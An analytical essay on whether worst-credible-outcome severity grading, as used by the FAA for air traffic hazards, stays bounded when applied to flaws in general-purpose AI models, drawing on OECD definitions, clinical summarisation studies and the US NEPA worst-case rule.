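# Whether worst-credible-outcome grading stays bounded for general-purpose AI systems

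## How worst-credible-outcome grading works and what keeps it bounded

Worst-credible-outcome grading is a safety management method in which an organisation rates a danger by the most severe outcome that people could reasonably expect from it, even if nothing bad has happened yet. Air traffic services have long worked this way, and similar vocabulary now appears in proposals for reporting AI failures.

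The method begins with a *hazard*, a condition or event that could lead to harm, whether or not it has. A faulty radio in a control tower is a hazard as soon as the fault develops, even if no aircraft are flying. A *near-miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The organisation gives each hazard or near-miss a *severity grade*, a step on an ordered scale, typically from something like "minor" to "catastrophic". The grade depends on the *worst credible outcome*, the most severe outcome that could reasonably follow from the hazard under stated conditions.

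Worst-credible-outcome grading counts harm that could have happened as well as harm that did. If two airliners pass 80 feet apart in cloud, nobody is hurt, and an organisation that counted only injuries would do nothing about whatever brought them so close. Fatal accidents are also rare, so an organisation that learned only from them would learn slowly, and only after people had died. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, similarly requires in its air traffic *Safety Management System Manual* (2026) that panels assessing hazards not assume an accident will never happen just because it never has. The agency keeps a database of near mid-air collisions for the same reason, and runs schemes through which pilots and controllers can report incidents without punishment.

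### What the FAA counts as credible

The FAA uses five severity grades. A *minimal* event has little or no effect on air traffic services. A *minor* event requires someone to act but leaves ample time. A *major* event could lead to an accident if nobody acted, but leaves enough time that an accident never becomes imminent. A *hazardous* event leaves almost no time to react, so chance may be all that prevents a collision. This grade also covers accidents without deaths or substantial damage to the aircraft. A *catastrophic* event is an accident with at least one death.

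A panel can grade only credible outcomes. An effect is credible if it is reasonable to expect it under the conditions that define the "system state" and within the lifetime of a typical air traffic control system, which the FAA puts at 30 years. The panel must also take existing safeguards into account.

This wording is fairly new. The FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2016) required a panel to find it reasonable to expect that the assumed combination of conditions would occur within the operational lifetime of a typical system, but gave no number of years. The figure of 30 years appears in the FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2022). The current edition applies the test to the effect itself rather than to the conditions, which is stricter, at least on paper. Heavy traffic in thick cloud is certain to occur within 30 years, but a collision in those conditions may well not. However,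 the FAA has left the older wording in the 2026 glossary, which also describes the worst credible effect rather loosely as the most unfavourable condition that is still "believable and possible" in the system state, so a panel that wanted a more pessimistic reading could find support for one.

The FAA has also reduced the weight given to the worst case. In 2016 it told panels to use whichever measure gave the higher severity, and in 2022 it still asked for the highest credible severity for each effect. Both editions included a table of worst credible severities for equipment failures. The 2026 edition replaces that table with examples of credible effects, and panels now grade each effect separately. All three editions contain the same warning that a milder effect can carry more overall risk because it happens more often. The worst credible outcome is therefore still the most severe one a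 panel considers, but it no longer automatically determines the grade.

### Three limits on the grade

The first limit is the *system state*, the operating conditions under which the panel assesses the hazard, such as weather, traffic volume, which runways are open, and whether the main power supply is working. The FAA wants the panel to use the state that most exposes the hazard, so the method leans towards pessimism. But the panel has to stay within the operating conditions and assumptions set out in existing documents. It must also describe the system before it looks for hazards, using a template called the 5M Model, which was optional in 2016 and is now compulsory. Its first entry is the mission, the "clearly defined and detailed purpose" of the system or change.

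How tightly this confines a panel is clear from an example in the 2016 edition. The panel's task is to assess a reduction in the spacing between aircraft, from 3 nautical miles to 2.5, on one stretch of the final approach to an airport. It goes on to consider the same spacing on earlier legs of the circuit. The FAA counts this as a failure to "bound" the analysis. (The agency uses that word for the scope of an assessment, which is a different matter from the bounded grading defined below.)

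Existing safeguards, called *controls*, also limit the grade. They include back-up radios, cockpit collision alerts and controllers' procedures. A panel may rely on a control only if it is already in place, not just planned, and has proved effective. Because aviation accidents seldom follow from a single failure, the panel has to work out how many controls would need to fail for the hazard to end in a catastrophe, and whether anyone could reasonably expect them all to fail at once.

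The finite lifetime also keeps the grading bounded. Given unlimited time, almost any physically possible combination of failures would eventually occur, so a credibility test without a time limit would exclude very little. A thirty-year limit allows for bad luck but excludes most freak sequences. The FAA also adds a numerical floor on probability for likelihood calculations.

Together these limits separate credible outcomes from merely possible ones. The FAA acknowledges that people often confuse the two, and recommends that panels check the historical record, use statistical data where they exist, and walk through the sequence of events that would lead to the worst outcome. Panels must settle severity before likelihood and treat the two as independent, yet "reasonable to expect within 30 years" is itself a rough judgement of likelihood. In practice, panels drop effects that fail this test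 and grade the rest by severity, however improbable they are within the credible range.

### One near-miss, step by step

Suppose two airliners are descending through cloud towards a busy airport when the controller's radio frequency fails, so the controller can no longer tell either crew to turn. A collision alert sounds in one cockpit and the pilot climbs in good time. The aircraft pass 300 feet apart and both land safely.

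The panel first describes the system, including its mission of keeping aircraft apart on the approach and the people, equipment, procedures and environment involved. The hazard is the loss of a single air-to-ground frequency. The system state is high traffic in weather that forces pilots to fly by instruments. The controls include an alternative frequency, the cockpit alert and the pilots' evasive action.

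Next the panel lists the credible effects. The FAA manual's example for this failure in this state is a traffic conflict in which a pilot has to manoeuvre in time, the aircraft come within 100 to 500 feet of each other, and a collision never becomes imminent. That fits the event, so the grade is major. A mid-air collision is still possible, but it would require the alternative frequency to be useless, the alert to stay silent and both crews to miss the danger on the same occasion. The panel leaves the collision out unless it has grounds to expect that combination within 30 years. If it knew, for example, that cockpit alerts were unreliable around this airport, it could justify a higher grade in writing.

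The grade also depends on where the agency sets the thresholds between grades. In 2016 the FAA classed any near mid-air collision closer than 500 feet as hazardous, so the same 300-foot pass would have scored one step higher.

The following examples, all from the 2026 edition, show how much the grade changes with the type of failure and the state of the system. The glide slope is the radio signal that guides an aircraft's descent to the runway.

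| Failure | System state | Example of a credible effect | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of one radio frequency | Clear weather, or cloud with low to normal traffic | Pilot changes frequency, or aircraft come closer than normal but stay over 500 feet apart | Minimal or minor |
| Loss of one radio frequency | Cloud, high traffic | Timely evasive action, 100 to 500 feet apart | Major |
| Loss of several frequencies at once | Any weather, high traffic | Narrowly avoided accident, or an accident without deaths | Hazardous |
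| Loss of glide slope signal | Cloud | Pilot abandons the approach | Minimal |
| False glide slope signal | Cloud | Aircraft flies at the wrong altitude and crashes | Catastrophic |

The last two rows illustrate the FAA's distinction between *loss of function*, where the crew loses its guidance, and *malfunction*, where the guidance is false. Misleading information is often more dangerous because the crew carries on with the landing, which it could have abandoned had it known the guidance was lost.

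### Bounded grading and saturation

The equipment examples in the FAA manual cover roughly forty effects. Two are graded catastrophic, and both involve misleading guidance to an aircraft on approach in cloud. Three are hazardous, and the rest are spread fairly evenly over the three lower grades. Somebody with a limited budget could use such a list to decide what to repair first.

Grading of this kind is *bounded*, meaning both that most hazards have a worst credible outcome below the top grade and that adding ordinary uses does not raise them all to that grade. For example, if the agency installs the same model of radio at one more airport, a panel can assess it under that airport's traffic and weather. A severe finding there does not raise the grade of a radio failure at a quiet airfield elsewhere.

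*Saturation* occurs when so many hazards share one grade that the scale no longer ranks them. In a hypothetical set of 100 hazards, there are 4,950 pairs. If the hazards are spread evenly over five grades, 4,000 of those pairs contain hazards with different grades, so the scale shows which is worse. If 95 hazards are in the top grade and five are in the one below, the scale ranks only 475 pairs, fewer than one in ten. Assessors do the same amount of work in both cases, but in the second they learn very little about which hazards to address first.

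Every severity scale has a top step that no hazard can exceed, but that alone does not make the scale bounded, because all the hazards could still be graded at the top. They could also all land on a lower step. If a cautious panel graded every hazard as major, its grading would meet the definition of bounded, but the ranking would be useless.

The top step also doesn't capture differences in severity within the *tail*, the rare, most severe part of the range of possible outcomes. For the FAA, catastrophic begins at one death, so an accident that kills one person gets the same grade as one that kills three hundred. This is tolerable in air traffic control because the size of an aircraft puts some limit on the loss, but other technologies may have no comparable limit.

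### The OECD's definitions for AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has the most developed official vocabulary of this kind for AI. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) set out working definitions after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. An *AI hazard* is a circumstance, or one or more events, in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident. Near-misses count as hazards. An incident is harm to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment, whether the AI system leads to it directly or indirectly.

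A *serious AI hazard* could plausibly lead to a death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious violation of rights; serious harm to property, communities or the environment; or a disruption of society that may exceed its capacity to cope. Potential harm therefore has only two levels, hazard and serious hazard. A hazard that might kill one person and a hazard that might overwhelm a country are both serious hazards, although Perset and Aranda use a separate term, *AI disaster*, for the largest harms once they have occurred.

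The words "could plausibly lead to" come with none of the three limits from air traffic control. Perset and Aranda don't specify a system state. They mention the operating context of an AI system, but as one of the places where a hazard may lie, and their notes on incidents expressly include misuse and uses outside the system's intended purpose. They give no instruction to take existing safeguards into account. They also set no period within which the harm has to be plausible; an annex mentions short, medium and long timeframes as possible criteria for classification, without choosing one. Applied to the radio failure, this wording would leave open whether to imagine a quiet night or a crowded approach in cloud, whether to assume a working collision alert, and whether the harm must be plausible within the next year or at any time in the future.

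The definitions serve a different purpose. Perset and Aranda wanted terms that many countries could share, and they deliberately left each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious, a judgement they call "highly context dependent". The paper was groundwork for a reporting scheme, which the OECD took up in *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025). An assessor could read "plausibly" as strictly as the FAA reads "credible", but would have to supply the system state, the controls and the time limit. Two assessors who supplied different ones could both claim to be following the definition.

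This task is manageable for many AI systems. Software that reads number plates at a car park has a purpose, a location and an operator, and a panel could describe all three in an afternoon. A *general-purpose AI model* is different because it can do many kinds of task and developers build it into many products. Each product gives the model a separate *deployment context*, which consists of the product itself and the task, users, permissions and safeguards within which the model works.

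In an invented example, a general-purpose model summarises documents well but occasionally drops the word "not". This is a *flaw*, a lasting tendency to err in a certain way, as distinct from any single error. If a reader notices that a summary has reversed the meaning of a sentence and corrects it before anyone acts on it, that event is a near-miss. Every request for a summary adds to the flaw's *exposure*, the number of occasions on which it could cause an error, just as flight hours do for a fault in an aircraft. In the FAA's terms, the error is a malfunction rather than a loss of function, because the model still produces a fluent summary on time, but the summary is wrong.

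A panel that wanted to grade this flaw by the FAA's method would have to start with the mission. One customer uses the model to summarize film reviews, another to summarize hospital discharge letters, and a third to summarize maintenance instructions. Each of these uses has a mission that can be stated in a sentence, but the model itself has none, and its developer may not know every product that contains it.

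## The argument that nearly every error gets the top grade

A panel that cannot state a mission for a general-purpose model has an obvious fallback. It can list the uses it knows of or can reasonably imagine, work out the worst credible outcome in each, and give the flaw the highest grade on the list. This looks like ordinary caution, and it extends the FAA's preference for the system state that most exposes a hazard. For a model with thousands of uses, however, it leads to a strange result, by an argument with four premises:

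1. The grade of a flaw is that of the worst outcome credible in any context in which people use the model.
2. People use general-purpose models in some contexts where grave harm turns on ordinary output, such as a summary or a date.
3. Almost any kind of error can occur in those contexts.
4. An outcome counts towards the grade if the error contributes to it, even if other things also have to go wrong.

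If all four premises are true, almost every flaw could credibly lead to someone's death. One death is enough for the FAA's top grade, so almost every flaw is graded catastrophic, and the grades no longer help anyone decide what to repair first.

The first premise sets the overall grade of a flaw f, G(f), to the maximum of g(f, c), the flaw's grade in context c, over all contexts c. A new product adds a context, which can raise this maximum but cannot lower it. Bounded grading requires that ordinary new uses leave most grades unchanged, and a maximum over an open-ended list of contexts does not guarantee this.

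### Three harmless errors

Suppose the invented model, which occasionally drops a "not", also sometimes misspells a word or gets a date wrong. People notice all three errors in places where nothing depends on them. A hospital then starts using the same model to draft discharge letters and admission notes.

| Flaw | Where somebody noticed it | Grade there | The same flaw in the hospital | Grade there |
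|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops "not" | Summary of a film review | Minimal | "Do not restart the blood thinner" becomes an instruction to restart it, and the patient bleeds to death | Catastrophic |
| Misspells words | A poem | Minimal | Hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, becomes hydralazine, a blood pressure drug, and a frail patient collapses and dies | Catastrophic |
| Gets dates wrong | A club newsletter | Minimal | A paracetamol overdose appears older than it is, and the patient misses the antidote | Catastrophic |

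One study makes the third row more plausible. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026) concerns ward-round records that a language model drafted for patients with acute poisoning, and the evaluators' inaccuracy category explicitly included incorrect dates.

Most people would not treat the three flaws as equally urgent. A misspelling usually produces a non-word, which a reader notices and corrects. A wrong date is harder to spot but often conflicts with other dates nearby. A sentence that has lost its "not" reads normally but means the opposite. In the argument, these differences don't affect the grade, which depends only on whether a fatal path exists.

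### The event and the flaw behind it

Much of the dispute over premise 1 comes from people grading different things. People who find it absurd to call a misspelling in a poem catastrophic are grading a single event that affects one reader, while those who insist that misspellings can kill are grading the model's lasting tendency to misspell, wherever it next appears. These views are compatible, so after the film review an organisation could record a minimal near-miss and, as a separate entry, a flaw whose grade is still undecided.

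There is good reason to treat models' trouble with "not" as a systematic flaw rather than unrelated slips. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested recent models on questions with and without a negation. In 37 to 71% of cases the models repeated the same answer, for example giving "Madrid" as a city that is not the capital of Spain. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, looked inside models whose weights are public and found components that handle negation correctly. But attention modules in the later layers, which control what information the model draws on, override these components with a cruder shortcut. Switching those modules off greatly improved the answers. Because the tendency has an identifiable mechanism, it will probably recur. Both groups studied questions rather than summaries, so their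 figures don't measure how often a model drops a "not" when it summarises.

Several recent severity scales grade only events that occurred. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) covers AI agents (models that act through tools such as email and file storage) and grades the worst action the agent took. The grade depends on the setting. For example, deleting a file counts as irreversible because the test drive keeps no earlier versions. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) also covers agents and uses a scale from 0 to 100. Its examples include a harmless formatting error at 0, closing an application by mistake at 50, and deleting critical files at 100. A misspelling in a poem would score 0 on this scale, without anyone having to consider what else the model might misspell.

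Medicine is a harder test because it is one of the contexts that premise 2 relies on. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to worst-credible grading. Three emergency physicians read notes that a fine-tuned Llama 2 model had written on 50 patients moving from the emergency department to a ward. They rated the safety of each note on the pessimistic assumption that it would replace the physician's own note and that nobody would correct it. Even so, they used four of the five grades, and none of their 150 overall ratings was in the top grade, life-threatening. The other grades, from most to least severe, received 7%, 18%, 40% and 35% of the ratings.

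Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, found even milder grades. One senior physician scored every error in 100 summaries by GPT-4, a 2023 model, from 0 to 7 for its potential to harm the patient. The mean score was 0.57, and only three errors scored 4 or more. The errors included reversals much like the dropped "not". One summary reported a negative result as positive for a bedside test that helps to tell a stroke from an inner-ear problem. Another reported an abnormal pelvic scan as normal.

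Two studies of medical summaries graded errors on a two-step scale, which should be the easiest kind to saturate, and each put about half of the hallucinations (statements with no basis in the source) in the top grade. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) devised the scale in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. An error is major if it could affect diagnosis or management and minor otherwise. They checked 12,999 sentences and classed 44% of the hallucinations as major, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026). A Japanese hospital then applied the same scale to AI-assisted discharge summaries and classed ten of 19 hallucinations as major, as *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* (2026) reports.

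These studies are small, several used models that are now old, and in all of them people graded particular outputs rather than flaws. Still, they make it hard to attribute saturation to pessimism or high stakes, because the grades spread out when assessors fix the context, even a dangerous one. Premise 1 instead lets the panel choose the worst context for each flaw separately.

The premise is still partly reasonable, because a developer maintains one model for all its customers, and a repair to the model's handling of "not" reaches both the film site and the hospital. Grading the film review alone would give the developer no reason to make the repair. A panel could instead record a separate grade for each context, as the FAA does for a radio failure, which would avoid giving nearly every error the top grade overall. But the panel would need to know the contexts, and a developer with two flaws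 and one free engineer would still have to compare two long lists to decide which flaw to fix first.

A better model that makes fewer errors poses less risk overall, but a flaw keeps its severity grade when it becomes rarer, unless it becomes so rare that the worst outcome is no longer credible. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* (2026) includes results from Grolleau and colleagues, who tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and found hallucinations in two of 100 clinical summaries and omissions in 25. One summary could have caused moderate harm.

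### Restrictions and safeguards

Premise 2 requires only one grave context, and examples are easy to find. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026) reports the comments of ten physicians on a summarising tool that is built into hospital record software and is now spreading nationally. The comments were mostly favourable, but one summary got a single word wrong, describing a patient's moderate aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe". A physician who believed it might have chosen the wrong treatment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists errors and unexpected behaviour among the ways general-purpose AI has already done harm.

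A developer can forbid such contexts in its terms of use. Hospitals would drop off the panel's list if every customer complied, but that is doubtful. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* (2026) cites a commentary on hospital medicine in which Maw and colleagues name, as one problem, the use of general-purpose AI before any institutional support exists. A commentary cannot show how common this is, but a panel would struggle to dismiss it as not credible. Under the FAA's standard for controls, a prohibition should lower the grade only if there is evidence that it works.

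Technical safeguards can miss errors for a different reason. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how providers screen inputs and outputs with automatic filters, send suspicious exchanges for slower, more thorough checks, and periodically review stored logs. The real-time filters look for harmful content or policy breaches. A discharge letter that wrongly tells a patient to restart a blood thinner contains neither, and a filter could recognise the mistake only by comparing the letter with the original notes. Automatic monitoring also misses much of what it is meant to catch. The paper cites Yan and colleagues (2025), who found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative AI cloud services.

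Checks by people are more promising. The physicians who use the chart tool remain responsible for verifying its summaries, and a hospital pharmacist may question a strange prescription. In a well-run hospital, several such checks would all have to fail before a dropped "not" killed anyone, so a panel might reasonably conclude that death is not a credible outcome there. But the panel would have to reach the same conclusion about every clinic, care home and worried relative using the model, because a single exception restores the top grade. The premise is therefore very hard to deny for a model that anyone can use, though it is weak for one that its developer offers only inside a single low-stakes product.

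### Errors that stay where they are

Premise 3 is more vulnerable. Errors do not always carry over from one task to another, even when the tasks seem to need the same skill. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that models preserved negation almost perfectly when translating between most languages. Negative sentences in Chinese appeared to be an exception, largely because the test looked for explicit words such as "not". In 89.8% of the apparent failures from Chinese into English, the model had used an opposite, such as "unclear" for "not clear", which kept the meaning. Together with the results of Yoon and colleagues, this suggests that a model can mishandle "not" when answering questions but handle it well when translating. A panel that had seen the flaw only in film reviews would need some evidence before assuming it also affects discharge letters.

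Other errors depend on the vocabulary of one field. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* (2025) examined summaries of reports on the removal of blood clots from arteries in the brain. Of the hallucinations, 45% put a vessel on the wrong side of the body and another 31% named the wrong reopened vessel. Such errors can't arise in a film review, but they don't count against premise 3, because they already occur in a grave context. Harmless fields have their own vocabularies and conventions too, though. If a model writes sonnets with thirteen lines or credits films to the wrong director, the flaw has no obvious way to affect its work in a hospital, and a panel could reasonably grade it minor.

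How many flaws are like this depends partly on how the panel describes them. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 questions about orthodontics to five models. The questions were a stress test, not a sample of normal use, and 45 of them deliberately included something that does not exist, such as an invented system of dental brackets. Of the 500 answers, 89.8% contained unsupported material, but only 13.0% contained anything that could change a patient's treatment. Allaf and Ozcan placed descriptions of non-existent brackets in a middle tier of a severity scale they drew up themselves, reasoning that these waste a clinic's time and money without altering treatment. The flaw therefore gets a moderate grade if the panel describes it narrowly, as "invents orthodontic brackets", but it belongs in the top grade if the description is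 "describes things that do not exist as if they did", because that could happen with a drug, a legal precedent or a safety valve.

A panel can thus move a grade several steps by rewording its description of the flaw. Evidence about the flaw's mechanism limits this freedom somewhat. If the same faulty attention modules cause a model to mishandle "not" on many subjects, as Zhou and colleagues' work might suggest, then "drops 'not' in film reviews" is too narrow a description. But for most flaws, nobody has traced the mechanism.

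Errors confined to harmless uses weaken the conclusion without overturning it. Suppose 20 of 100 flaws are confined in this way and spread evenly over the four lower grades, and the other 80 are catastrophic. The scale then ranks 1,750 of the 4,950 pairs, about a third, but it can't rank the 80 catastrophic flaws against each other, and those are the ones a developer would most want to rank.

### Contributing to an outcome

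Premise 4 resembles wording already in law. Under the European Union's AI Act, a malfunction is a "serious incident" if it leads "directly or indirectly" to a death or another listed harm, a phrase the OECD also uses. The Act's definition covers harm that has happened, so a panel that applies the phrase to potential harm goes beyond that definition. The OECD's definition of a hazard gives some basis for this, because it refers back to incidents.

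The three flaws depend on this premise to different degrees. The dropped "not" hardly depends on it, since a patient who follows the letter comes to harm. The misspelled drug name causes harm only if a pharmacist dispenses the wrong drug without querying it, and perhaps only if the patient doesn't notice that the tablets look different. A rule that limited how much others may add to the chain of causes would therefore lower the misspelling's grade first. A larger number of requests has the opposite effect, since a coincidence that isn't credible in one hospital may be credible across thousands.

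### The reply that the scale has a top step

Nearly every flaw could still get the top grade on a five-step scale, even though the scale is bounded in the sense that no flaw can go above the fifth step.

A stronger reply would raise the threshold for the top grade until few flaws reach it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-step scale that counts physical harm as catastrophic only above a million deaths. The third step, "substantial", covers 1 to 99 casualties. The fatal discharge letter, the fatal misspelling and the fatal date all fall there, so they share the third step instead of the fifth, and the scale ranks them no better than before.

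Saeri and colleagues also had to raise their threshold for catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, after a pilot found that some AI risks may already cost more than $10 billion each year. The change left a gap between grades, so a loss of $50 billion had no grade. The higher threshold was probably still sensible, but one that separates today's risks may need to move again as AI spreads.

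### Crowding at either end of a scale

The same work gives some idea of how many AI risks can end up at the top of a severity scale. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see a summary of one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts in 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 broad domains of AI risk, such as fraud, loss of privacy and false information. Experts rated only the domains they knew, so each domain had between 34 and 163 raters. For each domain, they divided 100 percentage points among the five severity grades to show how likely they thought each level of harm was over the next five years.

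Assuming governments and companies add no new safeguards, the panel gave 18 of the 24 domains at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. Even with practical, cost-effective safeguards, all 24 stayed at 5% or more. A grader who treated a 10% chance as credible would therefore put three quarters of the domains in the top grade, and one who drew the line at 5% would put them all there. The experts' probabilities also rank the domains, although the ranges of uncertainty overlap. They gave dangerous capabilities, a domain that includes skill at deception and weapons design, a 21.5% chance, and false information 12.8%. A rule that kept only the worst credible grade would discard this ranking.

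The percentages measure what the surveyed experts believe rather than how often outcomes have occurred. Saeri and colleagues use the 10% line as a convenient reference point and warn that small changes to the definitions of the grades could move individual domains across it. People who study AI risk may also be more worried about it than other experts, and those who volunteer for a survey on it may be more worried still. Most importantly, a domain such as "false or misleading information" contains thousands of possible flaws, and it would be surprising if something so broad carried no chance of catastrophe. The result is compatible with the argument about flaws but gives it little direct support.

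In records of actual events, most incidents get low grades, not the top one. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 75 incidents with autonomous vehicles between July 2014 and February 2025, taken from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on press reports. It rated 33 incidents negligible, 39 minor, three substantial and none severe, so the two lowest grades hold 96% of the incidents. The scale still separates negligible incidents from minor ones, but it is almost no help in identifying the worst cases.

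Abraham and colleagues point out that the ratings are a poor measure of physical harm. They record analysts' judgments of the impact on national security. The fatal crashes of a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in 2018 are rated neither severe nor substantial, although allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software are among the three substantial incidents. Press reports also tend to miss minor events, which if anything should have made the sample look worse than reality.

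The 96% and the 18 domains in 24 can both be right. The experts were forecasting society-wide harm from whole classes of risk, while the analysts were rating single events after the fact, in one industry and on a different scale. Neither study tests worst-credible-outcome grading, because nobody in either study graded a particular flaw by the most severe outcome it could credibly have. Such a test would have independent panels grade the same list of flaws, with and without a fixed context, and compare the spread of grades.

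### Counting one model's harm

An error can also get the top grade outside a hospital, depending on how incidents and harm are counted. Sidhu and colleagues list among the open problems of incident reporting whether repeated occurrences of one failure count as one incident or many, and how to count harm that a single model spreads over many people or separate deployments. None of the definitions they review settles these questions.

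Suppose a bookkeeping product uses the invented model to summarise supplier contracts, and the model drops a "not", leading 30,000 small firms to each pay a $5,000 fee they did not owe. On the scale of Saeri and colleagues, a loss below $10,000 is negligible, so a register that counts each firm separately contains 30,000 negligible incidents. A register that counts the flaw once records the same losses as a single loss of $150 million, which is severe, three grades higher.

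Air traffic control seldom has to choose between counting harmful events separately and counting them as one, since an accident happens to particular aircraft at a particular time and place. With a general-purpose model, a panel could count each event separately because the firms, the contracts and the people who might have caught the mistake were all different. It could also count them as one because the harm has a common cause, which one repair would remove. That common cause is also the best reason for grading a flaw rather than an event, so a panel that grades flaws for this reason but counts incidents one by one should explain why.

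## How far a chain of causes may run

The argument that nearly every flaw gets the top grade relies on a loose definition of cause, in which an outcome counts if the error contributed to it at all. A panel could lower many grades by requiring a closer connection between the error and the harm. But it would need a cut-off that excludes far-fetched chains of events and keeps the ones that kill people, which is difficult to find.

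Suppose a hospital note reads "do not restart the blood thinner", and the invented model drops the "not" when it turns the note into a letter for the patient's family doctor. Four more things have to happen before the patient dies: the hospital doctor who signs the letter misses the mistake, the family doctor decides to prescribe the drug as the letter says, the pharmacist doesn't question the prescription, and the patient has a fatal bleed.

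A *sole cause* is enough to produce the harm whatever anyone else does. The dropped "not" does not qualify, because a letter harms nobody until someone acts on it. If only sole causes counted, hardly any error in a text could be graded above the lowest level. The FAA also could not grade a false glide slope signal as catastrophic, because the signal causes a crash only if the crew follows it.

A *necessary cause* is one without which the harm would not have happened. Lawyers call this "but-for" causation. If the letter had included the word "not", the family doctor would have left the drug alone and the patient would have lived, so the error was a necessary cause. The doctor's decision and the pharmacist's silence were necessary causes too.

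A *contributing cause* is part of what produced the harm, even if the harm would have happened anyway. Perhaps the hospital's medication list also showed the blood thinner as current, and the family doctor would have prescribed it based on that list alone. The dropped "not" was then not necessary for the harm, but it still contributed, because the doctor relied on both documents.

The difference between necessary and contributing causes matters a good deal to an investigator explaining a particular death, but much less in worst-case grading. A panel that imagines the worst credible outcome can imagine a patient whose medication list was correct, which makes the error a necessary cause again. To lower any grades, the panel needs a rule about the length or strength of the causal chain.

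### Four steps at one in ten

If each of the four later steps has a one in ten chance of following the one before, the chance that a dropped "not" ends in death is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. Many panels would call that too remote to be credible.

However, multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Family doctors normally follow hospital letters, so nine in ten is more realistic for that step than one in ten, and the total rises to about one in 1,100. The letter will also seem to confirm the prescription if the pharmacist can see it. If that raises the pharmacist's chance of missing the mistake to one in two, the total reaches about one in 220, 45 times the original figure. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the common error of treating safeguards as independent when they rely on the same document.

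Several routes can also lead to the same death. The patient might follow the letter without seeing the family doctor, or a nurse might copy the instruction into a care plan. If twenty routes each have a chance of one in 10,000, and no two can occur together, the chance that one of them occurs is one in 500. A panel that tested each route separately could dismiss all twenty as too unlikely and miss the combined chance.

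### Three possible stopping rules

A panel could set a maximum number of further independent failures. With a limit of one, the death in the example is excluded, because both the signing doctor and the pharmacist have to miss the mistake. The family doctor's decision is not a failure, since following a hospital letter is normal practice. The misspelled drug name is excluded for much the same reason. The wrong date for a paracetamol overdose still counts, because one doctor who doesn't ask the patient again may be enough. The rule separates flaws that previously shared the top grade, and the panel can apply it without knowing any probabilities.

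However, the panel can still choose the context with the shortest chain. A relative who pastes the hospital note into a chatbot and still has some of the old tablets may act on the summary without a doctor or pharmacist checking it. That puts the dropped "not" back in the top grade. The count also depends on what the panel treats as one failure. Two people on an understaffed ward may miss a mistake for the same reason, which could count as one failure or two. A check that fails half the time also counts the same as one that fails once in a million.

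A minimum probability for the whole chain deals with unequal checks. If the panel ignores any chain that occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 errors, it excludes the original chain but includes the version in which the pharmacist sees the letter. But the grade then depends on a guess about pharmacists, and few panels will have measured figures for every step in every product. A minimum probability also excludes improbable catastrophes, which are a large part of the reason for considering worst outcomes.

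The panel could instead require evidence for every link. For the dropped "not", the effect of the drug is well established, and Yoon and colleagues' tests on questions give some reason to expect trouble with negation. The panel would still need evidence on how often doctors miss such mistakes when they sign model-drafted letters. This rule excludes invented links without excluding rare events, and it helps the panel identify what to find out next. But a chain can have good evidence for each link and still be very improbable as a whole. The rule could also exclude a new kind of harm, which may have no track record.

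American officials faced a similar choice in the 1980s, after a worst-case requirement had been in force for several years.

### The American worst-case rule

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires US federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects before they go ahead. The agency publishes its findings in an environmental impact statement, but may still approve a harmful project. The Council on Environmental Quality, part of the president's executive office, oversees the process, and in 1978 it issued rules binding on all federal agencies.

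One of those rules, which the Council on Environmental Quality (1986) later reprinted in full, required an agency to disclose any missing information, and to obtain it if it was essential and the cost was not exorbitant. If the cost was exorbitant, or nobody knew how to obtain the information, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it then went ahead, it had to include a worst-case analysis and indicate how probable that case was. The official record doesn't explain why the Council chose this requirement, but the Council on Environmental Quality (1985) thought it was apparently meant to stop agencies from giving uncertainties no weight.

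Courts applied the rule to remote events. *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* (Yost, 1983) describes *Sierra Club v. Sigler*, in which the appeals court, reviewing a proposed deepwater port at Galveston, Texas, required an analysis of a supertanker losing its whole cargo in the bay. The government objected that such a loss was remote, but the court held that the rule already dealt with remoteness by requiring the agency to state the probability. In 1984 another appeals court, in *Save Our Ecosystems v. Clark*, ordered the Bureau of Land Management to analyse herbicide spraying on the assumption that the herbicides cause cancer. The Bureau protested that this would be pure guesswork, because no credible data linked the chemicals to cancer at any dose.

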